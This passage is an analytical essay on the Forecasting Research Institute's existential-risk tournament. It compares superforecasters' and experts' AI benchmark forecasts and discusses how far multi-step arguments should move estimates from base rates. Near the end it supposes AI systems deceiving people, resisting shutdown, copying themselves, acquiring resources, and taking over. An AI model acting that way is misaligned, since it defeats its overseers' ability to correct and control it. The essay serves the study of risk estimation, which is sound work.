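The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 tournament questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The first three tests in this table cover mathematics problems, general knowledge and understanding long texts. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

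| | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but this would be double counting again, because much the same advances in language models lay behind all four results. Together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone, perhaps 4 to 1.

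Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did. For example, they expected machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they actually were. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that nothing would change, so the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, which failed for AI, would have served them well on many of the other questions.

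The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. This is a reason not to dismiss the superforecasters' low estimates, or the experts' high ones, over a few benchmarks. We can also work out which part of a sceptic's reasoning the benchmarks contradict.

The sceptics in the later study already gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase a risk of 0.12% only to 0.13%. A mistake about the speed of progress matters more if it also affects how long they expected AI to take to displace humans. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sceptic gives a 5% chance that AI displaces humans by 2100 and a 2.4% chance that this would then end in catastrophe, for a total risk of 0.12%. If faster progress persuades her to raise the 5% to 30%, her estimate rises sixfold, to 0.72%. That is still far below 20%, because she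 has kept the 2.4% the same, and AI benchmarks provide little evidence about whether such systems would want to kill everyone or could do so.

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so their medians may be different today. More recent estimates, such as Shlegeris's 35% chance of a takeover within ten years, come from individuals who chose to publish them, and can't show whether superforecasters have become more worried.

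### How far an argument should move anyone

Many of the sceptics distrusted arguments with several steps. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one stage may be stronger in the next.

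A worried participant in the adversarial collaboration noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants multiplied the probabilities of everything that would have to go right for it to survive. With six steps at 50% each, the sceptics' method gives a 1.6% chance of extinction and the other gives 98.4%. These numbers depend almost entirely on the choice of method, which amounts to choosing a prior.

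One can also treat an argument as a single piece of evidence. Its strength depends on how often people produce equally convincing arguments for dangers that turn out not to be real. If they do so for one false danger in ten, the likelihood ratio is at most 10 to 1, even if every real danger comes with such an argument. A ratio of 10 to 1 would raise a prior of 8.3% to 48%, but a prior of 0.45% only to 4.3%. To get from 0.45% to 50%, one would have to believe that fewer than one false danger in 224 has an argument this good.

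One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the worried side has to rely on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past must explain what will cause it, while a sceptic can simply say that nothing like this has ever happened.

Another commenter thought this was probably right but said it doesn't make the arguments more reliable. This commenter argued for staying near the base rate because long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not an exception. The commenter added that AI safety researchers have a motive to believe they are saving the world, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. Ignorance doesn't justify a higher number either. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, out of modesty, gives Yellowstone a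 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high.

A worried participant whom the study calls Wesley denied that the central argument about AI was long. He argued that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, and that they don't know how to control what it would want.

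Some people weight the argument and the base rate separately. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lets readers do this with an argument by Joe Carlsmith, which divides the path to catastrophe into stages. The estimates of those who reviewed the argument for Open Philanthropy imply a median risk of about 9%. Using an ordinary weighted average, a reader with a base rate of 0.45% would arrive at 7% if she gave the argument three times as much weight as the base rate, and at 2.6% if she did the reverse. But the reviewers presumably considered their own base rates when choosing their figures, so this method may also count the same history twice.

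The best reason to depart from a base rate is a mechanism that researchers can test step by step. In 1974 no industrial gas had ever damaged the atmosphere of the whole planet, so anyone relying on a base rate would have dismissed the chemists who warned about CFCs. The chemists argued that the gases last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that repeatedly destroys ozone. Chemists could check these steps in laboratories and with instruments on balloons, years before anyone saw a hole in the ozone layer.

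Researchers can test parts of the argument about AI in the same way, such as whether models deceive people or resist being shut down. They can't yet test whether a more capable system would kill everyone, and the sceptics' forecasts reflect this. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. Three independent findings of that strength would raise it from 0.1% to about 50%, but three findings about the same generation of AI models would not be independent.
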